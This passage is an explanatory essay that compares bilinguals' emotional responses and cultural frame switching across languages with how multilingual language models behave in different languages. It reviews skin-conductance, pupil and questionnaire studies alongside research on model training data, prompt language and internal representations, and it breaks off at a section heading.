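# Bilingual emotion and cultural frame switching as a comparison for multilingual language models

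## Bilingual speakers, multilingual models and the proposed comparison

Many people who use two languages report that they feel, describe themselves or make decisions somewhat differently in each. Psychologists have tested these reports in experiments. Some researchers now put similar questions to multilingual language models, which are single neural networks trained on text in many languages and able to answer in them. The proposed comparison likens such a model to a bilingual person with somewhat different emotional habits in each language.

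The writer Eva Hoffman was thirteen when her family moved from Cracow to Vancouver in 1959, and she later wrote a memoir of the move, *Lost in Translation* (1989). In a passage that the psychologist Catherine Caldwell-Harris quotes in Scientific American's *Your Language Shapes Your Morality*, Hoffman asks herself whether she should become a pianist. The answer is "No, you mustn't. You can't" when the question comes in English and "Yes, you must. At all costs" when it comes in Polish.

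Several things could explain that disagreement. Polish was the language of Hoffman's childhood, so its words may have moved her more. It may also have brought back the values of Cracow, where people waited all night for tickets to hear Artur Rubinstein play, as Zygmunt (2018) recounts in *Eva Hoffman's Brief Encounter with Émigré Life and an Immigrant Community*. English may have made her more detached because it was her newer language, as any newer language might have done. More simply, the question in Polish may have reminded her that she had hoped to be a pianist as a girl in Poland. We cannot tell from a passage in a memoir which explanation is right. Experiments can do better if they keep the claims they test separate.

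### Three claims about bilinguals

A first language, or native language, is one a person acquires from birth or in early childhood, usually at home. A second language is any language acquired later. A foreign language is a second language learned mainly through formal instruction. English was a second language for Hoffman, but it was hardly a foreign one in this sense, because she picked up much of it by living in Canada.

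One claim is that a second language has less emotional resonance than a first, meaning that its words evoke weaker feelings. Researchers measure emotional resonance through people's reports, behaviour or bodily responses. A common bodily measure is the skin conductance response, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance from sweating. Caldwell-Harris found that this response was smaller in the second language of bilinguals who had little immersion in it. In *The challenges of communicating emotions in a foreign language*, Dewaele gives a common explanation, which is that people learn a first language amid intense emotional contact with others, and its words take on rich associations that a classroom rarely supplies.

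The pattern has exceptions. Dewaele adds that a later language can overtake the first and become the "language of the heart" for people who have lived and loved in it. The laboratory evidence is also mixed. *Neurocognitive mechanisms of emotional interference in native and foreign languages* cites some studies that found weaker emotion in the second language and others that found no difference. According to *Effect of culture relatedness on affective neural responses to words*, early studies often recorded stronger bodily responses in the first language, depending on the age and context of learning, but behavioural results have been less consistent. The order in which someone learned two languages therefore seems to be a proxy, probably for how much of their emotional life went on in each.

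A separate claim, cultural frame switching, is that bicultural people shift between culturally learned ways of interpreting things when a cue brings one culture to mind. Bicultural people have internalised two cultures, which many bilinguals have not. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Switching*, a textbook chapter, defines the shift by the language in use, but its examples include pictures. Chinese Americans who saw icons such as Superman leaned towards explaining behaviour by a person's character, and those who saw icons such as the Great Wall leaned towards explaining it by circumstances. Language is therefore one cue among several, and it can prompt a shift without any loss of feeling. For example, when Chinese–English bilinguals report lower self-esteem on a Chinese questionnaire than on an English one, Caldwell-Harris suggests that Chinese may have brought to mind a norm of modesty.

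The foreign-language effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by using a foreign language instead of a native one, whichever languages these are. In the best-known example, more people approve of pushing one man off a footbridge to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The review chapter *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) explains how researchers rule out culture as the cause. They test native Spanish speakers in English and native English speakers in Spanish. If both groups' judgments shift in the same direction when they use the foreign language, neither culture can be the reason.

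Psychologists disagree about the mechanism. The leading explanation is weaker emotion, and another is reduced sensitivity to social norms. Using a foreign language also takes more mental effort, which might push people towards intuition and make some biases worse. The effect tends to disappear when a problem is emotionally neutral or mainly numerical.

The three claims predict different results in an imaginary experiment. Suppose that Koreans who learned English at school and Americans who learned Korean at school answer the same questions in both languages. If answering in a foreign language changes the answers, the Koreans' answers should shift in English the same way the Americans' answers shift in Korean. If the culture associated with the language changes them, both groups should give more typically American answers in English, though perhaps only slightly, because a school course may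 not make anyone bicultural. If the later language has weaker emotional resonance, both groups should feel less when using it, but their judgments need not change.

### Emotion concepts and the words for them

The idea that bilinguals have separate emotional habits for each language draws on constructed emotion theory, which holds that an emotion arises when a person uses learned concepts to make sense of sensations from the body and the surroundings. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, compare an emotion to table salt, which has properties that neither sodium nor chlorine has. A pounding heart in a dark alley becomes fear when the person interprets it using the concept of fear. Instances of one emotion vary widely (an angry person may shout, scowl or even smile), so Lindquist and colleagues argue that the shared word holds them together in memory.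 In experiments they cite, people who had temporarily lost easy access to the meanings of emotion words saw scowls and wide eyes as merely unpleasant. Hoffman describes the same process as a language learner in a passage reproduced in Language Hat's *Lost in Translation*. When she heard the words "She grimaced ironically", she felt she had grasped a new piece of experience. From Polish she kept *tęsknota*, a word that adds sadness and longing to nostalgia.

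If people learn emotion concepts partly through words, someone with two languages may have two partly different sets of these concepts. A language-indexed emotion repertoire is a set of emotion concepts, associations and habits that is more available in one language than in another. Anger may be an example. Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, associates it in many Western settings with blocked goals and self-assertion, and in Japan with a breach of harmony and a wish to repair it. Rival theories hold that emotions are inborn kinds that don't depend on vocabulary, and Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, were still responding to an attempt to reconcile the two views. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* notes that the constructed view would be falsified by evidence that people can experience and perceive distinct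 emotions without conceptual knowledge. The three claims about bilinguals don't depend on which view is right. Even if emotions are inborn, a word from childhood could set off a stronger bodily response, a questionnaire could call up a norm of modesty, and a foreign language could change what someone chooses.

### How a multilingual model is made

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text to improve the predictions. Developers train the same weights on text in all the languages rather than building a separate network for each. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) documents this process unusually fully for a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data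 in languages other than English.

That share is high. Most developers do not publish the language mix of their training data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from the models' output. They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages, assuming that this output mirrors the training text. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

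| Estimated share of text | English | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese project) | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Takase and Honda checked their method against Llama 2, whose developer did publish a breakdown, and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80. These support the order of the languages better than the size of each share. But English dominates by too wide a margin for errors in the estimated shares to explain it.

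The mix of languages in the training data may matter more for cultural knowledge than for reasoning. Across the models that Takase and Honda compared, scores on mathematics and general knowledge questions in Japanese rose with the total computing used for training, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computing used on Japanese text specifically. The fit is loose because the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways.

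Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* explains that developers teach the model to play a helpful and honest character, and that the model may fall back on patterns of human behaviour from pretraining, including emotional ones, when their instructions don't cover a situation. Developers choose the languages for post-training separately. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used 149, far fewer than in pretraining. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) compared post-training in English alone with post-training in English plus one other language, and the bilingual version scored higher in about 74% of configurations. Those scores measure accuracy, not whether an assistant that acquired its manner mostly in English keeps that manner in Thai.

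### Prompt language and internal representation

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model, and the prompt language is the language it is written in. The model may answer in another language if the user asks for one. Nguyen and Tieu (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, varied the two languages separately, using English and Norwegian, 68 questions and five models. Answers in English averaged 428 words after an English prompt and 268 after a Norwegian one. Answers in Norwegian were 41% shorter after an English prompt than after a Norwegian one, so the mismatch between the languages, rather than Norwegian itself, apparently shortened the answers. An experimenter who changes only the prompt language and lets the answer follow it could not detect this effect.

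Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, which can be in a different language from the prompt. When Takase and Honda gave a Llama 3.1 model mathematics problems in Russian, it solved 62% when reasoning in Russian and 68% when reasoning in English.

A persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a native speaker of Korean, can also change the answers. In *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025), researchers told models that they were native speakers of Mandarin or Dutch who knew no other language. They also wrote that instruction in Mandarin or Dutch, so persona and prompt language changed together. The distinction between the two matters for the comparison with bilinguals, because Hoffman doesn't need an instruction to answer as a Polish person when someone asks her a question in Polish.

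The network computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers as it processes a prompt and produces an answer. An internal representation is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something, such as a topic or an idea. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same patterns for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a pattern for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar patterns across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in the later layers.

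Researchers can look for emotion in the same way. An emotion direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks an emotion concept, such as fear. Researchers can strengthen it to see how the output changes. Anthropic found emotion directions that changed a model's behaviour, and added that the findings don't show whether models feel anything. For a model, "emotional response" therefore means only what it writes, how it rates things, and how active its emotion directions are.

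### What the comparison predicts

If a model resembles a bilingual in the proposed sense, its emotional responses should be weaker in some languages than in others, most likely those that supplied little of its training text or little text about intimate life. A test has to keep the content the same across languages and also measure how well the model handles each one, since a model that writes Swahili poorly will probably sound flat in it on any subject.

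The comparison also predicts that a model asked the same question in Japanese and in English will answer more like Japanese people in Japanese and more like Americans in English. Researchers looked for this kind of shift when they gave cultural psychology tests in two languages to GPT, an American model, and ERNIE, a Chinese one. A difference between the languages supports the comparison only if it goes in the predicted direction. Researchers also need to separate the language of a question from its subject. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) varies the two independently, and the models it tested did better on questions about a culture when the questions were in that culture's language. This finding is about knowledge, and a model could know more about Japan in Japanese without taking on a Japanese outlook.

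The prediction about foreignness is harder to test. A model's judgments should depend on how foreign a language is to it, whichever language that is. But models don't learn one language at home and another at school, so researchers must choose a substitute measure of foreignness, such as the language's share of the training text or the model's accuracy in it, and different measures may rank the languages differently. Researchers also need the crossed design that made the human result convincing, with one model for which English is familiar and Chinese is foreign, and another for which the reverse is true. This is difficult with the models in the table, because even the Chinese and Japanese ones seem to have been trained mostly on English. Purpose-built models could make this design possible, and Harrasse and colleagues have trained some without any English.

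Passing such a test would not establish the cause, because different causes can produce similar output. A bilingual may give a sad story a low rating in her second language because the words move her less, or because she missed a nuance. A model may give it a low rating because it saw few sad stories in that language, because post-training taught it a neutral tone there, or because the translator chose a milder word. A version of this problem appears in *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where the moral judgments of 13 models changed with the language, but the moral abstractions they applied did not become local to the same degree.

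## Turkish–English speakers and the bodily response to emotional words

Much of the later work on emotional resonance builds on an experiment published in 2003 by Catherine Harris (later Caldwell-Harris), Ayçiçeği and Gleason. They tested 32 native Turkish speakers living in the United States. Pavlenko's *Affective processing in bilingual speakers* (2012) reports that all of them had begun English after the age of 12, had moved to the US between the ages of 16 and 31, and had lived there for four years on average.

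The participants saw or heard words and short phrases in both languages and rated how pleasant each one was, while electrodes on their fingertips recorded skin conductance. The words were neutral, positive (*bride*, *joy*), negative (*cancer*, *death*) or taboo. The phrases were reprimands that parents use on children, such as "Shame on you!" and "Go to your room".

Taboo words produced the largest skin responses overall. Both taboo words and reprimands produced larger responses in Turkish than in English, and the gap was widest for reprimands. It was also wider for items participants heard than for items they read. Afterwards, several participants said they could hear, in their minds, family members scolding them in Turkish.

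The result is sometimes reported in reverse. In one sentence, the short conference abstract *Psychophysiological Studies of Emotional Arousal to Bilingual Speakers' First and Second Languages* (Harris, 2003) reports larger responses in the second language. This must be a slip, because the abstract later describes English reprimands as causing little arousal, and Harris's staff page at Boston University reports larger responses in the first language.

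A more serious difficulty is that everyone in the experiment had learned Turkish first and English second, and reprimands may be harsher in Turkish, whoever hears them. Pavlenko takes this possibility seriously because people who speak only English don't react to reprimands as the Turkish speakers did. She suggests that English-speaking parents may scold less severely. Testing Americans who had learned Turkish would have helped to settle the matter. Puntoni, De Langhe and Van Osselaer did include people with each first language when they asked 64 trilingual people in Belgium to rate advertising slogans in French and Dutch. Participants found slogans in their first language more emotional, whether that was French or Dutch. But rating a toy advertisement is different from having a bodily response to a scolding.

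### What a skin response shows

The autonomic nervous system controls the sweat glands, and people can't easily sweat on purpose. A skin response to a word appears about 1 to 1.5 seconds after the word. Researchers like the measure because it doesn't depend on what participants believe about their own languages.

Skin conductance tracks arousal, meaning how activated the body is, and arousal is common to many emotions. Jankowiak and Korpal (2017), in *On Modality Effects in Bilingual Emotional Language Processing*, point out that even sadness, which psychologists usually class as a low-arousal emotion, may look the same as anger or fear in a skin conductance recording. Attention and mental effort also raise skin conductance.

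Pavlenko illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about German Jews who fled to English-speaking countries before the Second World War. Schmid had analysed interviews with 35 of them to measure how much German they had lost. The time of departure predicted the loss, and those who left last, when persecution was turning into genocide, had lost the most. Their age when they left and how little German they had used since then did not predict it. Some avoided German because they associated it with the Holocaust, and others treasured it as the language of their childhood. Pavlenko suggests that German words might arouse both kinds of speaker equally, in which case readings from their fingertips would be the same for affection and for horror.

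A small response is also ambiguous. Skin responses shrink as people get used to a task, so a flat reading may come from a participant who has stopped paying much attention.

### Arousal that may come from effort

The Turkish speakers in the US might have responded strongly to Turkish because they were surprised to hear it in an American laboratory, or because they were homesick. Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn therefore repeated the experiment in Turkey with 70 university students who had learned English as a foreign language. They left out the taboo words, hoping for larger and more even responses to everything else. *Emotion and lying in a non-native language* (2009) reports that the students still responded less to English phrases than to Turkish ones, and that the gap was again widest for reprimands. Surprise and homesickness therefore can't be the whole explanation.

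In their second experiment, 45 Turkish students read true and false statements aloud in both languages. Some statements concerned religious belief or family, and others concerned things like a favourite drink. Lies produced larger responses than true statements in both languages, as earlier research on lying would suggest. But in contrast to the first experiment, English statements of every kind produced larger responses than Turkish ones, even though the students rated their Turkish lies as more strongly felt. The researchers attributed this to anxiety about performing in a weaker language.

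Similar students responded more to Turkish when they listened and more to English when they spoke. If effort and nerves explain the stronger response when speaking English, researchers need to account for both before treating a larger response in one language as evidence of stronger feeling.

One way to deal with them is to measure responses to emotional and unemotional words in each language, then compare the two differences. If English adds the same effort to every word, the subtraction removes it. Toivo and Scheepers (2019), in *Pupillary responses to affective words in bilinguals’ first versus second language*, used this method with pupil size, which increases with both arousal and mental effort. They tested 32 Finnish and 32 German speakers at the University of Glasgow, all highly proficient in English, along with 32 people who spoke only English. For each language they chose 30 arousing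 words (such as *riot*) and 30 calmer ones (such as *swamp*), avoiding translations of the same words and matching the sets as closely as possible for length, frequency and abstractness. Each word appeared for at most a quarter of a second.

Participants recognised 98% of the words on average, with no appreciable difference between the languages. Even so, the difference in pupil response between arousing and calm words was larger in their first language. German and Finnish speakers showed the same reduction in English, although German is much closer to English than Finnish is. Effort could explain this only if the calm English words were harder for these speakers than the arousing ones, which is unlikely because the words were matched. This is probably the best evidence that words in a later language arouse people less. The words were also fairly ordinary, which helps answer Pavlenko's objection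 that taboo words and reprimands do not represent a whole language well.

Other pupil studies have found similar results. Toivo and Scheepers describe one by Iacozza, Costa and Duñabeitia, in which Spanish speakers read sentences about, for example, a hostile terrorist or a civil receptionist. Their pupil responses to the two kinds of sentence differed less in English than in Spanish, though their ratings of how emotional the sentences were showed the same difference in both languages. *Introducing grip force as a nonverbal measure of bilingual feelings* reports that pupil responses and grip force both showed a stronger reaction to emotional material in the first language, while verbal ratings did not. People can evidently recognise that a sentence is emotional without being much aroused by it.

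### Sad stories and films

People mostly encounter words in conversations and stories, so single words are an odd test of how language affects them emotionally. Jankowiak and Korpal instead used short narratives about the death of a relative, terminal illness, physical abuse and the loss of a child. Their 27 participants were Polish students of English who had started learning it at school at about age nine and were now advanced. They showed weaker skin responses to the English stories than to the Polish ones. Separate groups of raters had judged the stories about equally sad in both languages, so a milder translation is unlikely to explain the difference.

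The Polish students had higher skin conductance when reading than when listening, but only in Polish. By contrast, Harris and her colleagues had found stronger responses to Turkish when people heard it than when they read it, which fit the idea that a first language gets its emotional force from being heard in childhood. Jankowiak and Korpal suggest that readers may relate a written story to themselves more readily. The advantage of hearing may also apply mainly to things that parents actually say.

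In a 2022 experiment, Polish–English speakers watched film clips with no Polish or English in them, chosen to put them in a good or a bad mood. Between clips, half of them judged whether Polish sentences made sense, and the other half judged English sentences. For people working in Polish, a measure of the number of skin responses averaged 0.75 in the bad mood and 0.28 in the good mood. For people working in English, the averages were 0.70 and 0.83, with no reliable difference between moods. Both groups reported similar drops in mood after the negative films.

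The researchers concluded that people are less sensitive to changes of mood when working in a second language, but the averages allow another interpretation. Negative films produced about as many skin responses in English as in Polish, but positive films produced far more in English. The responses were also larger in English regardless of mood, which the researchers attributed to the effort of judging difficult sentences in a second language. That effort could have raised the readings during the positive films and hidden a difference between moods.

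### Word tasks that find no difference

Much of the contrary evidence comes from tasks that measure reaction times. In an emotional Stroop task, participants name the colour of a word while trying to ignore its meaning. A taboo word usually slows them down because it catches their attention. If such words have less emotional force in a second language, they should cause less delay.

Emotional words often delay bilinguals' responses at least as much in their second language as in their first. Eilola, Havelka and Sharma found similar delays in both languages of 34 Finnish–English speakers. Sutton and colleagues found longer delays in the second language of 64 Spanish–English speakers, for whom English had become dominant. *The Effect of Taboo Words and Reprimands in an Audio-Visual Modified Stroop* (Fernandes, 2018) presented taboo words in sound and print together. They slowed native and non-native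 speakers of English, with no significant difference between the groups. Reprimands made both groups faster, so the delay may not be a general measure of emotional force. Fernandes adds that the non-native speakers had learned English early and may have behaved like native speakers for that reason.

An experiment by Eilola and Havelka helps to explain these results because it recorded reaction times and skin conductance together. Negative and taboo words in English slowed 32 native speakers and 31 Greek speakers to a similar degree, but raised skin conductance clearly only in the native speakers. Pavlenko concludes that two separate processes are involved, and that a reader can automatically recognize a word as unpleasant without reacting to it physically. In her account, some people who learn a language late or in a classroom process the meaning of its words, including their emotional meaning,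 with little bodily reaction, which would still allow taboo words to slow them down.

Bodily responses tend to show the difference between languages and reaction times tend not to, but there are exceptions. Colbeck and Bowers flashed words in rapid succession and asked participants to report a colour word. After a taboo word, native English speakers missed the colour word 13.9% of the time, and Chinese speakers working in English missed it 5.6% of the time. The gap remained when the researchers counted only participants who could define all the taboo words (13.0% against 6.7%). Results from memory tests are mixed, and in some of them Turkish speakers remembered emotional words better in English, perhaps because they had worked harder to understand them.

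### The survey on swearing

Laboratory samples are small. The largest body of evidence comes from an online questionnaire that Dewaele and Pavlenko ran between 2001 and 2003. It had 1,039 respondents in its first stage and 1,579 by the end. The respondents, who had 75 different first languages, rated the emotional force of swearwords and taboo words in each of their languages and reported which language they used when angry.

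Respondents felt that swearwords had the most force in their first language, and a language had less emotional force the later it came in the order of learning. Nearly half said that "I love you" carried more weight in their first language. Languages learned at least partly outside the classroom had more force than those learned only in class. A language also had more force when people had started learning it younger, used it often or spoke it well.

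The respondents were an unusual, self-selected group. 71% were women, more than half had a master's degree or doctorate, and 79% worked or studied in fields connected with language, so they probably had theories about their own languages. The survey also shows that we can't infer a language's emotional force from a person's choice to use it. Respondents who had shifted away from their first language used it less to express emotion but still felt its swearwords strongly. Some people swear in a later language because it feels weaker and brings less guilt.

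### Age, proficiency, use and setting

People who learn a language late also tend to learn it in a classroom, use it less and speak it less well. If late learners respond weakly to emotional words in that language, the cause could be the age at which they learned it, the classroom setting, less use or lower proficiency. A few results help to separate these explanations.

In a 2004 experiment, Harris compared two groups of Spanish–English speakers. Fifteen had started English before school or soon after, at less than four on average, and now found it the easier language. Another 21 had started at about eight, had moved to the US in their teens or twenties, and still found Spanish easier. The early group responded about equally to the two languages, while the later group responded more to reprimands in Spanish. The age at which they started English may explain this difference, but so may their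 dominant language. Both groups responded most strongly to taboo words in English. Pavlenko attributes this to a shift towards English as the dominant language, but that can't explain the later group's response, since they were still dominant in Spanish. Her other suggestion, that swearing may be more acceptable in Spanish-speaking settings, fits both groups.

Harris's conference abstract covers 31 Spanish–English and 35 Mandarin–English speakers. Those who had spoken Spanish or Mandarin from birth but now rated their English as better responded about equally to both languages, so learning a language first is evidently not enough to keep the response to it stronger. High proficiency in a second language is not enough to make the responses equal either, since the advanced Polish students and the Glasgow participants still responded less in English. In Dewaele's survey, too, the first language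 felt stronger even to people who considered themselves equally proficient in another.

The clearest evidence on frequency of use comes from Degner, Doycheva and Wentura, who tested German speakers of French and French speakers of German. People generally judge a word faster when it follows another with the same emotional tone. In their second language, participants showed this effect only if they used that language often in daily life, whether it was French or German. But many of these frequent users were French speakers living in Germany, so they had also had more chance to quarrel and make friends in German. The task also measures how quickly people register a word's emotional tone, and the Stroop results show that they can register it without much arousal.

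Caldwell-Harris's explanation, similar to Dewaele's, is that a language feels emotional when people learn and use it in emotional settings. On this account, early learning matters mainly because childhood is full of such settings. Pavlenko describes how a small child hears words together with faces, smells, touch and tone of voice, and how the words become tied to memories and feelings. Taboo words and reprimands become tied to punishment.

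This account predicts that late learners should respond strongly to second-language words from parts of life where they have had strong feelings in that language. Vanek and Tovalovich tested Russian speakers at UK universities who had learned English late, comparing neutral words like *circle* with university words like *plagiarism*. Skin responses to the university words were no weaker in English than in Russian. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but the result is hard to explain by age of learning alone, because every participant was a late learner.

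*Social acquisition context matters* describes a cleverer way to hold proficiency constant. Researchers recorded Americans' brain activity as they read American and British taboo words. All the words were in the participants' native language, and raters had confirmed that they were taboo. Only the American words produced a heightened response, which proficiency in English can't explain. Familiarity might, since Americans hear British swearwords less often, but the result fits the idea that people have to learn a taboo among those who enforce it.

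The most direct test of setting comes from India, where many people speak Hindi at home and use English mainly in academic life. *Processing of Emotional Expressions in Hindi L1-English L2 Bilinguals* measured skin responses to emotional material from personal and professional contexts in both languages. English produced high responses only in the professional context, as the emotional-setting account predicts, but Hindi produced high responses in both. If only a language's usual setting mattered, Hindi should have produced weaker responses in the professional context, unless the participants also use a good deal of Hindi at work. The first language seems to keep its emotional effect even in settings where people seldom use it, and early learning is the most obvious explanation.

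## Bicultural people whose self-descriptions and feelings change with language

Skin responses show how strongly a word affects someone, but not whether the person interprets events differently in each language. In *Multicultural Minds* (2000), Hong, Morris, Chiu and Benet-Martínez tested for a shift in interpretation, using pictures instead of language as the cue. The participants were students in Hong Kong, a mostly Chinese city and former British colony where much education is in English. Some saw American icons, such as the flag and Superman, some saw Chinese icons, such as a dragon and the Great Wall, and others saw neutral drawings. Then, in what looked like a separate task, they saw a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and judged whether it was leading the others or being chased by them.

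Morris and Peng had earlier found that Americans tended to explain such scenes by the front fish's own motives, while Chinese people gave more weight to pressure from the group. The icons shifted the Hong Kong students' explanations in the same directions. Students who saw Chinese icons were the most likely to think the group was chasing the fish, those who saw American icons were the least likely, and the rest fell in between. Because the pictures were assigned at random, the differences in wealth and schooling that complicate comparisons between countries can't explain the result.

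### How a cue changes an interpretation

Hong and her colleagues treat each culture as a body of knowledge, so one person can have several. Someone who lives in two cultures learns a network of linked ideas from each, including ideas about why people act as they do. A cue associated with one culture activates its network, and for a while those ideas come to mind more easily, which psychologists call greater accessibility. The person then uses them to interpret whatever comes next. *How cultures move through minds*, a working paper on this approach, adds that the ideas must also be applicable to the task, as an idea about group pressure is when explaining behavior but not when adding up a bill.

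Zhang, Morris, Cheng and Yap found fairly direct evidence of greater accessibility in experiments that Language Magazine describes. After seeing Chinese icons, Chinese immigrants were more likely to name objects in English by translating literally from Chinese, calling pistachios "happy nuts" and a bulldozer an "earth moving machine". They also recognised such translations faster. People are unlikely to say "happy nuts" to please an experimenter, so the icons probably brought Chinese words to mind. The participants also spoke English less fluently after seeing Chinese images or when talking to a Chinese face.

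Wong and Hong (2005) tested whether cultural cues affect behavior only when the ideas they bring to mind apply to the situation. They used a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Bicultural students cooperated more with friends after seeing Chinese icons than after seeing American ones. The icons made no difference with strangers, presumably because the ideas they brought to mind were about obligations to people one knows.

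Oyserman and Lee (2008) pooled experiments that used cues to bring individualist or collectivist ideas to mind, and found moderate effects on styles of thinking and small ones on values and self-descriptions. Even these estimates may be too high, because journals tend to publish successful experiments and several famous experiments with similar cues have failed to replicate.

*New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (2025) extends the picture test beyond Hong Kong. The researchers found the shift in young people, but not in older adults born before China began its reform and opening policy in 1978. They had predicted this difference, reasoning that people who had never internalised a Western culture would have no second frame for a picture to activate. The comparison is a useful check, although the older adults probably also differed from the younger ones in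 schooling and familiarity with psychological tests. The researchers did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to their predictions and analysis in advance.

### Questionnaires in two languages

Ross, Xun and Wilson used language as a cultural cue in *Language and the Bicultural Self* (2002). They randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to answer a questionnaire in Chinese or English. Canadian-born students of European or Chinese descent answered it in English for comparison. The students described themselves in their own words, completed a standard self-esteem scale, and rated their mood and their agreement with Chinese cultural views.

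The students who answered in Chinese described themselves more often as members of groups, agreed more with Chinese views and reported lower self-esteem than the other groups. They also made about as many unfavourable statements about themselves as favourable ones, and reported similar levels of positive and negative mood. The other groups were more favourable about themselves and reported better moods. Ross and colleagues suggested that bicultural people may store their East Asian and Western identities separately, with each language activating the identity that goes with it.

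The Chinese-born students may have been less self-critical in English because a second language stirred less emotion, but weaker emotion is unlikely to explain why they also described themselves less often as members of groups. The translation is a more serious worry, because only one group used the Chinese questionnaire and any odd wording in it would have affected that group alone.

*The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD* (2024) cites a survey of managers in Hong Kong who answered in Chinese or English. In English, they rated conformity and tradition as less important and achievement and hedonism as more important, which brought them closer to American managers. Lee, Oyserman and Bond (2010), in *Am I doing better than you*, found that language also affected how favourably bilinguals compared themselves with other people.

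"WEIRD" in the 2024 paper's title stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The paper's language experiment is valuable because it measured work instead of opinions. Researchers randomly assigned 2,065 bilingual people in India to do an image task in Hindi or English. Some participants received money for their work, and others received a message about a social norm. Money increased effort over the social norm message by 27% in Hindi and 52% in English. The researchers had already found that money had a larger advantage in the United States and Britain than in India, so the shift went in the direction that frame switching predicts.

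English may have reminded the participants of Indian workplaces, where people expect to be paid, rather than of Western culture. They came from a Facebook group for people preparing for competitive job exams, and fewer than one in seven were women. For many of them, English may be mainly the language of exams and paid work in India.

### Feeling good and bad at the same time

Ross and colleagues compared average moods, while Perunovic, Heller and Rafaeli (2007), in *Within-Person Changes in the Structure of Emotion*, examined how positive and negative feelings go together. They asked East Asian Canadians to keep a diary of their feelings as they moved between their two cultures. When participants had just been speaking a non-Asian language or felt more attached to a Western culture, their bad feelings tended to be low when their good feelings were high, and vice versa. This association disappeared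 when they had been using an Asian language or felt more attached to an Asian culture.

In the invented example below, a Korean Canadian rates her feelings from 1 to 7 at five moments after speaking English and five after speaking Korean. Each set is ordered by positive feeling, from lowest to highest.

| Positive feeling | Negative feeling after English | Negative feeling after Korean |
|---|---|---|
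| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Her average positive feeling is 4 and her average negative feeling is 3 in both languages, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But after English the two have a correlation of −0.8, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. After Korean the correlation is zero, so we can't predict how bad she feels from how good she feels. In the fourth row, she feels quite good and quite bad at once.

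The diary usefully follows people through their ordinary lives, but nobody assigned them a language. Someone might speak Korean with her parents and English at a job interview, and those situations differ in much more than language. The relation between positive and negative feelings also changes for reasons unrelated to culture. For example, it tends to become more strongly inverse around events that matter to a person. If more of those events happened in English, the diary could show the same pattern without any frame switching.

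Psychologists often attribute the East Asian pattern to dialectical beliefs, in which opposites can both be true. *Emotional complexity* compares this explanation with interdependence, the tendency to see oneself as closely connected to other people, using English-language online texts from ten countries and reports of emotional experience from six. Interdependence explained more of the variation between countries and individuals than dialectical beliefs did. The people a bilingual speaks Korean with may therefore affect their emotions more than any ideas about contradiction that come with the language.

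### A direct test of language on patterns of emotion

Zhou, Dewaele, Ochs and De Leersnyder (2021) randomly assigned 178 Chinese–English bilinguals, who were born in China and had lived there for most of their lives, to report on emotional situations in Chinese or in English. They then measured each person's emotional fit, or how closely the person's pattern of feelings matched the pattern typical of a group. For example, if British people usually feel angry and only slightly ashamed in a certain kind of situation, someone who feels very ashamed and hardly angry fits the British pattern poorly. The researchers worked out the typical patterns from monolingual British and Chinese people.

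Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that answering in English shifted bilinguals' emotions from the Chinese pattern towards the British one, as would be expected if English switched them to a British frame. The monolinguals fitted their own culture's pattern best, and the bilinguals fitted both patterns about equally well. Bilinguals with little exposure to English-speaking settings had a lower emotional fit when they answered in English, but the drop was smaller for those who had better-quality interactions in English.

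Language alone therefore had an effect, though it was not cultural frame switching. It looks more like trouble reporting emotions in a language people have rarely used to talk about them. The bilinguals also fitted both patterns fairly well, which suggests that the patterns overlap a good deal. That would make a switch between them hard to detect.

A person's whole setting may affect their emotions in ways that the language of a survey does not. De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita (2020), in *My Emotions Belong Here and There*, compared the emotions of Korean Americans and Turkish Belgians with the patterns typical of Korea and Turkey. Participants' emotions fitted these patterns better in settings connected with their heritage culture, and when they spent time with friends from it. Such settings usually include the heritage language, along with family, food and other people's expectations. Perunovic's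 participants were in settings like these when they used an Asian language, whereas Zhou's were filling in a form. This may be why only Perunovic's participants showed a cultural shift, although the two studies also measured different things.

### When people switch the wrong way

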